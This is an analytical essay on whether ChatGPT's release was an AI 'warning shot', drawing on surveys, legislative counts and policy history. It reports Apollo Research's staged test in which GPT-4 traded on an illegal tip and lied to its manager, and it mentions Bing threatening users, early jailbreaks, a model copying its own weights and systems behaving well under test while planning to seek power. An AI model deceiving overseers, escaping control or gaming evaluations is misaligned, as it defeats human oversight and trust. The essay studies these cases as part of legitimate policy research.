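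Still, the study comes close to directly testing whether ChatGPT served as a warning. By April 2023 the sceptics could have been using it for four months, and GPT-4 had just come out. Their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 0.10%, and after two months of discussion it was 0.12%. ChatGPT hadn't made this group expect a catastrophe, but many of them thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one remarked that a 1% risk would be a high risk.

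Sceptics may prefer demonstrations to theory because precedent favours their view. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory. Sceptics can simply say that nothing like this has ever happened. A demonstration rules out that answer only for what it demonstrates. Elmore had thought of self-replication as the best remaining chance of a warning shot, and later wrote that AI had already gone past that point. If she is right, the event that was supposed to impress sceptics most happened without much public alarm.

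### Staged demonstrations

Researchers can arrange a convincing event rather than wait for one. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the research organisation Apollo Research showed a test, involving no real money, in which GPT-4 played a trader at an invented investment firm. The firm was under pressure to make money, and an employee passed on a tip about a coming merger. The model identified trading on the tip as illegal, did it anyway, and then denied to its manager that it had done so.

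This kind of demonstration shows a machine doing something its owner wouldn't want, so it is harder to mistake for an advertisement than Sputnik or R1. Officials also don't need a theory of intelligence to see what is wrong with an AI trader that lies. But researchers wrote the whole situation, including the pressure and the tip, so a sceptic can reasonably ask how often anything like it would happen in a situation they hadn't written. A more natural set-up would help to answer that, but it would give the researchers less control over the result. They would also have to run the test many times to show how common the behaviour was, and the resulting percentage would be less vivid than a single example of the machine lying.

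*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how to create a common understanding of AI risk, so that governments and others would support building the means to halt AI development. A LessWrong commenter has suggested that campaigners could do this by designing different demonstrations for politicians, military officers and the wealthy. They would describe each demonstration to its audience beforehand and get the audience to agree that if it succeeded, something had to be done. The commenter hoped for firm commitments but thought even a loose agreement would be worth having.

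An agreement of this kind would make it awkward for officials to decide afterwards that the test had never mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it had sceptics write down in advance what each event would mean to them. But its study also shows how hard this is to do well, because after two months of work on the questions, people were still arguing about what counted as avoiding shutdown. The official who made the promise may also have left office by the time the demonstration is ready. The choice of audience matters too, since a general who watches an AI system break into a computer network may agree that something has to be done but respond by ordering a similar system.

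### Advances that nobody notices

If demonstrations warn people mainly by surprising them, the pace of progress could make them less effective. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the early advances of modern AI were easy to recognise because each seemed to go from nothing to something. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that no human expert would have expected. In 2022 ChatGPT showed the public for the first time what a large language model could do. Large advances now arrive every few months with each new model, and someone who only glances at the headlines sees steady progress. The essay compares this person to a spectator beside a racetrack, who sees only a blur whether a car is going 150 or 400 miles an hour, although the faster car would be a remarkable feat of engineering.

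Later advances are probably also harder to see because judging them takes more skill. Anyone can judge whether a computer is holding a normal conversation, but few people can judge a proof or tell a good attack on a computer network from a brilliant one. Once a system is better than its user at a task, further improvements look much the same to that user. Somebody who mostly asks a chatbot for recipes may notice no difference between one model and the next.

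The size of an advance has had little to do with how visible it was. ChatGPT was a modest step beyond models that developers were already using. DeepSeek's R1 didn't clearly surpass the best American models, and it came out more than two years later, when the public was supposedly used to AI, yet it set off Nvidia's record one-day loss in market value. People noticed R1 because it was Chinese and cheap, and because the stock market losses gave journalists a number to report. Later advances could still get attention if they came with a similar story, though the story may have little to do with the danger.

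People who are regularly asked about gradual progress also notice it. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and others. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months before. This doesn't mean they had become more afraid, since impact includes more than catastrophe. But they revised their views because someone kept asking, and a legislature could arrange regular surveys without waiting for another ChatGPT.

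## What attention followed ChatGPT, and what did it change?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, several organisations were already regularly surveying people about AI, and others were counting how often politicians mentioned it. Their figures separately measure four things that accounts of the "ChatGPT moment" tend to conflate: use of ChatGPT, attention to AI, concern about AI, and concern about catastrophic risk. Use and attention grew enormously. Concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then levelled off, at least in the United States. Concern about catastrophe is harder to trace, and among AI researchers it hardly changed in the first year.

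### Use of the product

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which draws on OpenAI's own records, reports that ChatGPT had more than a million registered users within five days. The more famous figure of 100 million users within two months is much less certain. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported it as an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, based on web traffic data from the firm Similarweb. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2023) preferred the number in a news report that cited two people with knowledge of the figures. They said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, whereas UBS had estimated 13 million daily visitors.

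The later figures are more reliable because they come from OpenAI. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. That last figure equals nearly a tenth of the world's adults, although some people have more than one account. A year later the total had passed a billion, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and in September 2026 OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put it at 1.2 billion a week.

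Few of these people seem to treat ChatGPT as a sign of danger. Chatterji and colleagues used software to sort about a million messages by topic, and nearly 80% were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. By June 2025, 73% of messages had nothing to do with work. The earliest users also used ChatGPT somewhat less over the course of 2023, when politicians became preoccupied with AI. The number of users is good evidence that people noticed a new capability, but it can't show what they concluded from it.

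### Attention from politicians

The yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI includes a count of how often AI is mentioned in national legislatures. The *AI Index Report 2024* found 1,247 mentions in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74%. *Policy and Governance*, from the next edition, shows a further rise of 21% in 2024 across 75 countries. Its total for 2023 is lower than the earlier edition's, so the two sets of figures don't form one series.

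The change in the US Congress was sharper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022 and 131 in 2023. There were still 102 in 2025, so the interest lasted. Members of Congress proposed 88 bills about AI in 2022, 171 in 2023 and 221 in 2024, according to the latest count in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), but only four passed in 2024.

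New laws did not follow the same pattern as talk. Stanford HAI counted new AI laws in 116 countries and territories and found that the record year was 2022, which ChatGPT can hardly have caused, since it came out on November 30. Legislatures passed fewer in the next two years, 30 in 2023 and 40 in 2024. This count is a poor guide to how much governments did, because laws take time and it treats a minor amendment that mentions AI as equal to the EU AI Act.

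The share of witnesses from industry also rose, from 13% in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while the share from universities fell from 26% to 15%. More attention to AI therefore gave AI companies more chances to tell legislators what AI meant.

### Concern about AI

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

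| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

The 14-point rise in concern between 2022 and 2023 is the best evidence that the public's view of AI changed. Pew polled Americans in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and again at the start of August 2023. Concern in December 2022 was almost the same as in 2021, but most Americans had probably not heard of ChatGPT yet, so this doesn't show that the release had no effect. The rise came over the next seven and a half months, when a great deal else happened.

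Concern has not kept pace with use since then. The number of weekly users grew roughly twelvefold between late 2023 and September 2026, while the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited stayed between 50% and 52%. But after 2023, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

Young people also use ChatGPT heavily; Chatterji and colleagues found that people under 26 sent nearly half of adults' messages to it. Familiarity evidently doesn't always reassure people. But young people's worry seems to be largely about work. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% by June 2026. Someone who expects job losses would count as concerned in Pew's main question even if they had never thought about extinction.

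Other countries may differ. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 report, optimism and nervousness about AI both rose worldwide in 2025. Pew's question doesn't show that kind of change well, because a person who becomes both more hopeful and more anxious stays in the middle category.

### Concern about catastrophe

The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and again in October 2023. It put two questions about extinction to respondents both times, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results:

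- When the question was about future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5% in both years. The average went from 15.7% to 16.2%.
- When it was specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI systems, the median was 10% in both years. The average went from 20.5% to 19.4%.

Only 149 people answered the first of these questions in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023. The 2022 group was so small that the average could have risen by about four percentage points without the survey detecting it. Many people also answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can stay the same when opinion shifts slightly. But the survey found no large change in the typical researcher's fear of extinction, which would have been hard to miss.

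The same surveys did find that researchers expected AI to advance much sooner. In 2022 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In 2023 it gave the same chance by 2047, 13 years earlier. A year of startling products had apparently convinced the researchers that other abilities were closer than they had thought, but not that catastrophe was more likely. Many of them probably knew about large language models long before the public did, which makes the change in dates more surprising and the lack of change in their estimates of extinction risk somewhat less surprising.

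*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in late 2025. They judged that 18 of these had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack might cause without killing anybody. Five risks, including inequality and environmental harm, stayed above 10% even if people took practical precautions. These estimates are higher than the 5% from 2022, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become more afraid.

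There is less evidence about the public because few pollsters asked about extinction before ChatGPT. Monmouth University did so in 2015, when 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. In late January 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before the events of that spring, the figure was 55%. The increase can't be credited to ChatGPT with any confidence, because it could have come at any time in the roughly eight years between the polls. The Politico poll of September 2026 is even less useful for isolating ChatGPT's effect, because by then Americans had heard almost four years of other news about AI.

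### What became of the safety measures

People who credit ChatGPT with opening a policy window usually point to the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, the summit at Bletchley Park in England, the AI safety institutes and an American executive order. All four date from 2023, and they have fared very differently.

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by what people used them for, with strict rules for uses such as hiring and none for a general-purpose chatbot. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the companies that make the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy nearly undid this in November, partly to help European companies compete, but negotiators reached a deal in December. The Act requires all makers of general-purpose models to publish certain information about them. Makers whose models pose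 a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 calculations, must also assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, as Stanford HAI records, a few weeks after the Commission published a voluntary code to help companies meet them. Under the Act, the Commission had to wait another year before it could fine anyone for breaking them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone many of the rules on high-risk uses, which companies had expected to take effect in August 2026. The proposal left the duties on general-purpose models largely unchanged, so the part of the Act that owes most to the events of 2023 has been among the more stable.

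The executive order was shorter-lived. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. It had required companies to tell the government when they were training exceptionally powerful models and to share safety test results, and had given federal agencies dozens of tasks. Agencies had already finished many of these tasks by then, but the revocation ended companies' duty to report under the order. On 23 January, Trump issued another order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

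At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was an unusual success for people who worried about extreme risks, but it committed nobody to anything specific. Later summits moved to other subjects, and the name changed accordingly, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. In Paris, 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

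Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in the same week as the Bletchley summit. The institutes employ technical staff who test advanced models, sometimes before companies release them. A year later, nine countries and the EU had joined an international network of such bodies, and Stanford HAI notes that the members raised more than $11 million for research. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, but both continued to test models. The British institute still studies whether AI systems could escape human control, so its work changed less than its new name suggests.

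American states took up some of what the federal government dropped. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It probably addresses fears of an AI catastrophe more directly than any other American law. The federal government has tried to restrain such laws. The Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI from a spending bill in July 2025, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

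There is also one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with members well beyond the EU. Governments began the preparatory work in 2019, so the convention is hard to describe as a response to ChatGPT. It is even harder to describe as a response to the risk of extinction, because it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

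### Investment and enthusiasm

Companies responded faster than governments did. Microsoft announced another multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, as Hu reported. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, the next day. Meta released its Llama language model to researchers later that month. The competition had begun before these announcements. The news report that Willison quoted said OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to keep other companies from upstaging it.

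Private investment in American AI companies was about $47 billion in 2022, according to the AI Index for that year. In 2025 it was $285.9 billion, about six times as much. That is also about 14 times the $20.4 billion that Stanford HAI estimates the US government spent on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024.

Governments wanted a share of the technology too. Stanford HAI lists a $47.5 billion Chinese fund for semiconductors, a $2.4 billion package in Canada and a $100 billion project in Saudi Arabia, all from 2024 or soon after. France announced $117 billion, most of it private money. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan on innovation, infrastructure and exports. That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. People have compared it to the Manhattan Project, which is an uncomfortable comparison because warning shots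 are supposed to make governments hesitate.

The number of regulations can mislead for the same reason. Stanford HAI counts 58 federal regulations related to AI in 2025, a pace that has held steady since the sharp rise after 2022. But 28 of those came from the president's office, in a year when that office was trying to remove obstacles for the industry. A count of official documents about AI measures attention, and it rises whether the government tightens or loosens the rules.

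Spending on AI is hard to compare directly with efforts to limit it, but it seems clear that enthusiasm for AI has lasted better. Investment stayed high after Trump returned to office, while he revoked the main American safety measure of 2023 on his first day.

### What can ChatGPT take the credit for?

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users and declared love to them, OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4, thousands of people had called for a pause, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Any of these events could have caused some of the concern and policy that followed. The timeline lists them alongside the polls and official responses.

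| Date | Event | Link to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | None |
| Summer 2022 | AI Impacts surveys researchers | None, so it serves as a baseline |
| October 2022 | US restricts exports of advanced chips to China | None |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 6 December 2022 | EU governments agree a position on the AI Act that covers general-purpose systems | None, since they had drafted it earlier |
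| Mid-December 2022 | Pew finds 38% of Americans more concerned than excited | Too early for much effect |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests further in OpenAI | Probably some |
| February 2023 | Google announces Bard; Microsoft releases its Bing chatbot | Strong on timing |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Weak, since OpenAI had trained it by August 2022 |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause | Indirect; the letter names GPT-4 |
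| 31 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority blocks ChatGPT | Direct |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | Indirect |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman testifies to the US Senate | Strong |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on the risk of extinction | Indirect |
| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces the Bletchley summit | Indirect; eight days after the statement |
| 14 June 2023 | European Parliament votes for duties on makers of foundation models | Strong on urgency, weaker on the idea |
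| Early August 2023 | Pew finds 52% more concerned than excited | Mixed with everything above |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts repeats its survey | Mixed with everything above |
| 30 October – 2 November 2023 | US executive order; Bletchley summit | Indirect |

Italy's decision is the only official act in the table that was plainly about ChatGPT itself, and it concerned privacy. The authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI made some changes, and the service was back within a month.

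The AI Act is the best example of ChatGPT getting too much credit. EU governments had been discussing general-purpose systems since 2021, and their position of 6 December 2022 already covered them. That was six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for them to have drafted it in response. ChatGPT still had an important effect on the law already under way. It made the subject urgent and easy to explain, and the Parliament's stricter version would probably have been weaker without it.

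Dozens of governments had also published national AI strategies before ChatGPT was released, starting with Canada in 2017. According to Stanford HAI, more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, some of which had no formal AI policy five years earlier. ChatGPT may well have encouraged these later strategies.

Events that depend on one another are harder to judge. The pause letter might have attracted few signatures if ChatGPT hadn't shown so many people what its organisers were talking about. But the letter took GPT-4 as its limit, and its organisers would have had reason to write it even if OpenAI had never released a free chatbot. The British government had been talking to AI companies and reading about extinction for weeks before it called the summit. ChatGPT was a background condition that made these later warnings easier to hear. The drought during which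 Hansen gave his warnings could be said to have done the same, but people don't call the drought itself the warning.

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, some company would almost certainly have released a fluent chatbot during 2023. GPT-4 was already finished and OpenAI meant to release it. Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 that it chose not to launch, and Google had another. If so, ChatGPT mainly affected when people noticed AI, perhaps bringing that forward by less than a year. A few months could still matter, because the European Parliament could still rewrite the AI Act. If the Parliament had voted before chatbots drew wide public attention, the rules on general-purpose models might have had to wait for a new law.

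The order of events may have mattered too. Most people first met ChatGPT as something amusing and useful, and heard two or three months later that a similar system had behaved alarmingly. If the alarming system had come first, investors might have been slower to invest. The evidence is inconclusive, but Pew's figures fit the idea that worry came with the later events. The 2022 poll is a weak test because it came just two weeks after ChatGPT's release, which is not long for a new product to reach the average American.

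### Which of the three streams moved?

Kingdon's policy window requires a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics. After ChatGPT, problem recognition advanced the most, but attention was spread across several problems. Pew's respondents worried about jobs, and Italy's regulator about personal data. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses appeared before Congress on general AI governance, the most of any topic, followed by 74 on national security and defence. Catastrophic risk did reach the agenda, as the wording of the Bletchley declaration shows, but alongside many other concerns and mostly after people had made the case for it.

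Policymakers had few solutions ready. The most durable change took place in the EU, which had a draft law that legislators could amend. Nobody in Washington had anything comparable. When Altman told senators in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, no bill in Congress would have done so, and experts did not agree on what a licence should require. The rise from 88 proposed bills to 221 suggests that politicians wanted to be seen to act before they knew what to do. Only four bills passed in 2024, but Congress passes a small fraction of the bills on any subject, so this is weak evidence that it did unusually badly on AI.

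ChatGPT did little to move the politics stream. The leaders who acted in 2023, US President Biden and UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, had taken office before its release, and both had left by the end of January 2025. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. In the two-stage version of Kingdon's theory that Signé describes, an agenda window opened almost everywhere, but a decision window opened mainly in the EU. Because Biden could act without Congress, the American response came quickly, and his successor could undo it without Congress too.

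Attention to AI lasted after ChatGPT's release, though people who hope for a warning shot often worry that the public will soon lose interest. Congress heard from more than five times as many witnesses on AI in 2025 as in 2022, and Americans were as concerned about AI in June 2026 as they had been in the summer of 2023. But the government in Washington that had been willing to use this attention for safety was no longer in office.

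## Under which definitions does ChatGPT count?

People who call ChatGPT a warning shot may mean OpenAI's release of the program, the ability it revealed, or the attention that followed. These came at different times. According to OpenAI, the language model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November, and most of the attention to catastrophic danger came the following spring.

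Some people already knew about the ability before ChatGPT's release. Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people* reports that OpenAI's researchers didn't regard ChatGPT as fundamentally more capable than their earlier models, and that software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Liam Fedus, a scientist at the company, said they hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance", and nobody there was ready for a hit. The release changed how many people saw the ability. GPT-3 took about two years to gain a million subscribed users, according to Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022), while ChatGPT had a million users in five days.

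The essay *Warning Shots* opens with a story that helps to distinguish an existing condition, the warning that reveals it and the effect of that warning. While living in Rome, its author ate at the local pizzeria several times a week, knowing it was unhealthy, and stopped only when a routine blood test showed high levels of fat. The fat was there before the test, just as the ability of OpenAI's models was there before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The test result was the warning shot, and the change of diet was its effect.

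The best candidate to test against the definitions is ChatGPT's release, including what the program did for its users in the first few months. A warning shot has to be an event, which rules out the program's abilities. Attention is an effect, so it can be evidence that a warning shot occurred, but GPT-4 and the open letters of 2023 drew some of the attention that people credit to ChatGPT.

### Definitions that depend on what happened

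The strictest definition, on the EA Forum's *Warning shot* page, requires a global catastrophe, so ChatGPT doesn't count. It also doesn't count under the narrow sense in AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, which requires disastrous consequences such as mass death.

Whether ChatGPT counts is less clear under a lower standard of serious harm. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that much of this wording is vague. ChatGPT might have qualified if the definition had been in force, because Italy's data protection authority thought OpenAI had mishandled personal data, and EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. But legislators wrote the definition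 to decide what companies must report, and a privacy breach doesn't point to a larger catastrophe.

Families have since sued OpenAI and other companies over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. If courts agree, those deaths would be serious harm by anyone's standard, and probably obvious, real-world harm in Evan Hubinger's sense. But they wouldn't make ChatGPT's release a warning shot, because they came later and can't explain how people reacted in 2023. *Warning Shots* describes the first of these lawsuits as a possible warning in itself, though probably one that few people noticed.

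Joseph Carlsmith's definition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) requires a strategically aware system that seeks power in ways its designers didn't intend. Carlsmith had already ruled out GPT-3's false statements, and ChatGPT's were much the same. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* defines a warning shot more loosely, as a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential disaster. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users persuaded it to break its own rules, which could count as misalignment if the term is read broadly.

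ChatGPT is an odd choice as a display of misalignment, because it was among the first widely used examples of a language model doing what people asked. Carlsmith had noticed that GPT-3 seemed to contain a lot of useful knowledge, including basic medicine, but that users struggled to get at it because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text and not to be helpful. ChatGPT was popular largely because OpenAI had partly solved this problem.

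Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in February 2023, is a better candidate than ChatGPT, though it may have been reproducing a kind of story from its training data, with no goal of its own. A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggested a much clearer case, in which someone catches a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of its developer's control. That would show both impressive technical ability and obvious misalignment, whereas ChatGPT showed only the ability.

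### Definitions that depend on how people reacted

Daniel Kokotajlo's definition requires more than half of the relevant sceptics to change their minds about existential risk. The typical AI researcher's estimate of that risk was the same in 2023 as before the release, so ChatGPT almost certainly doesn't meet this definition. Nobody ran a similar survey of government officials, who also count as relevant, but if most of the sceptics among them had changed their minds, policy would probably have changed more.

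A commenter in Kokotajlo's thread, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, proposed that an event should count only if it makes half of the researchers working on AI capabilities stop that work for at least six months. The commenter worried that someone could be persuaded of the danger and respond by working full time to build advanced AI first, believing they knew how to avoid that particular failure. ChatGPT fails this test by a wide margin, since companies hurried to release competing products. The worry also proved reasonable, as Elon Musk signed the pause letter and then announced a new AI company within four months.

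ChatGPT does not count under Charbel-Raphaël's definition, which requires more than half of policymakers to want AI development to stop. Nothing close to that happened. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, says that politicians are "waking up to the gravity of the threat" but that regulation has been slow. Politicians can recognize the threat and still be far from wanting to stop AI development.

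Oliver Guest's Risk Awareness Moment, or Ram, is harder to judge. It requires enough concern to make extreme measures possible. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* counts a measure as extreme if it is very burdensome or far outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without seeming absurd. Guest's example of a measure outside the window is the pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. An example of a burdensome measure is close monitoring of how companies use large computing clusters. Guest mainly had in mind burdens that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

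In April 2023, Guest thought that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing had moved the American public closer to a Ram. For academics, the evidence was the pause letter, which then had 1,404 signatories, many from other fields. But Guest pointed out that a single machine learning conference had attracted 30,000 people in 2021. For the US government, the evidence was its restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, but these came out the month before ChatGPT.

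The measures governments took in 2023 weren't very burdensome. Telling officials about a training run costs a company far less than hundreds of millions of dollars. But some of these measures might have seemed absurd a year earlier, and a pause went from an eccentric idea to one that politicians had to have an opinion on. ChatGPT probably helped bring a Ram closer without causing one, though we can't easily be sure, because a measure can be possible without anyone trying it.

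The forum's broader term, "warning sign", covers any event that raises concern about a kind of existential risk. It sets no minimum, so ChatGPT qualifies if it alarmed Holly Elmore and a few others. AISafety.info describes a similar broad sense but requires that AI caused the event. ChatGPT's release fits this requirement poorly because OpenAI's managers decided on it, but AI did cause the conversations that surprised people.

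### Attention to AI or to extreme risk?

The broad definition requires an event to make extreme future risks salient to policymakers and the public. Suppose one minister reads about ChatGPT and asks for a briefing on cheating in exams, while another asks whether a more powerful successor could escape human control. Both now pay more attention to AI, and a count of speeches about AI would include both, but only the second minister's reaction meets the definition. If everyone had reacted like the first minister, ChatGPT would not count as a warning shot under this definition, however many people used it.

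*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) says that the possibility of a large language model taking over the world and killing everyone became a major topic of public discussion after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Baum suggests that this was arguably the first time real AI systems, rather than imagined future ones, had made people worry about a takeover. This is probably the best support for counting ChatGPT under the broad definition. But Baum treats the two releases together, and the pause letter came out only eight days after GPT-4, so it's impossible to tell how much of the discussion ChatGPT would have started alone.

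Coverage before the letter seems to have mentioned the danger without focusing on it. In January 2023, Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* reported that Microsoft was investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI. It also quoted Sam Altman's worst case for AI, "lights-out for all of us". The article could have left readers worried about extinction, but its headline was about how Altman had built "the world's hottest technology".

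ChatGPT therefore drew nearly everyone's attention to AI, but at first it drew a smaller group's attention to extreme risk. By the end of 2023, extreme risk was on governments' agendas too, but the letters and several other events had helped put it there. The table shows whether the release counts as a warning shot under each definition.

| What the definition requires | Does ChatGPT count? | Main reason |
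|---|---|---|
| A global catastrophe | No | The release caused nothing of the kind |
| Serious harm | No | The likeliest early harm was to privacy, and the alleged deaths came later |
| Misbehaviour by a weaker system | No | It mostly did what people wanted and showed no sign of seeking power |
| Most sceptics change their minds | No | Researchers' typical estimate of the risk didn't move |
| Most policymakers want a stop | No | No government came close to calling for one |
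| Extreme measures become possible | Probably not | The measures of 2023 were mild, though a pause became open to debate |
| Concern rises | Yes | The definition sets no minimum, and some people were alarmed |
| Extreme risks become salient | Only with help from later events | The release drew attention to AI, and others then drew it to extreme risk |

### Was it a successful warning shot?

An event can meet a loose definition and still have little effect. In August 2026, the MIRI researchers who examined AI-caused pandemics set out eight criteria that an event must meet to lead to effective action against the danger from superintelligence. They graded several kinds of event, including cyberattacks and military uses of AI, as pass, fail or uncertain on every criterion except the last, which depends more on preparation than on the event. They didn't grade ChatGPT, so the grades for it in this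 table are this report's own.

| Criterion | What it means | Grade for ChatGPT | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | People still have time to prevent the catastrophe | Pass | It came years before any system that could plausibly cause one |
| Visceral | It makes an impression | Pass | People used it themselves |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough to feel like a single moment | Pass | It reached a million users in five days |
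| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what the audience thought plausible | Pass for the public, uncertain for specialists | Specialists already knew similar models |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI was behind it | Pass | OpenAI presented it as AI |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Fail | Investment and competition grew |
| Response available | Someone has a suitable policy ready | Uncertain | The EU had a draft law, but the United States had nothing similar |

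ChatGPT meets most of these definitions more easily than a disaster would, because everyone knew that AI was involved. Investigators might never trace a pandemic to a chatbot, even if one had helped cause it. But ChatGPT caused little of the obvious harm that a pandemic would.

ChatGPT meets the timeliness criterion, but it gave people plenty of time partly because it was too weak to show them the behaviour they needed to prevent. Carlsmith prefers early warnings because they are easier to control and leave more time to respond, but adds that the most worrying behaviour requires a fairly sophisticated system. For example, a system can't behave well in tests while planning to seek power afterwards unless it understands that it is being tested.

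### Why backlash is the hardest criterion

The pause letter and Americans' growing concern about AI in 2023 amounted to some backlash. But worry about AI at work or in schools isn't necessarily opposition to building more powerful systems, and companies and governments, whose decisions mattered most, mainly wanted more AI.

The MIRI researchers found the same weakness in military technology. Suppose a drone running AI-written software can defeat ten drones running the best older software. Officers who see this are likely to want the software for their own side, and a government that falls behind will want to catch up. Soldiers who distrust AI at first also tend to become less hostile as they use it. ChatGPT was similarly useful to students and office workers, so people had a more immediate reason to welcome it than to oppose it.

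Fear might not slow AI companies down much either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which each competitor decides whether to deploy advanced AI first or let a rival do so. If the AI causes a disaster, everyone suffers the same loss, whoever deployed it. A warning shot may convince competitors that this loss is larger than they thought, but that doesn't change their decision, because the loss is the same whether they or a rival deploy first.

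Suppose a company thinks that its own system and its rival's each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that the disaster would do damage D. Its expected loss is 0.1 × D whichever company goes first, so a larger D gives it no reason to wait. If it instead thinks the rival's system has a 20% chance, its expected loss is 0.1 × D higher when the rival goes first, so a larger D gives it more reason to go first itself. In the model, a warning shot therefore speeds up the race when each competitor trusts itself more than the others.

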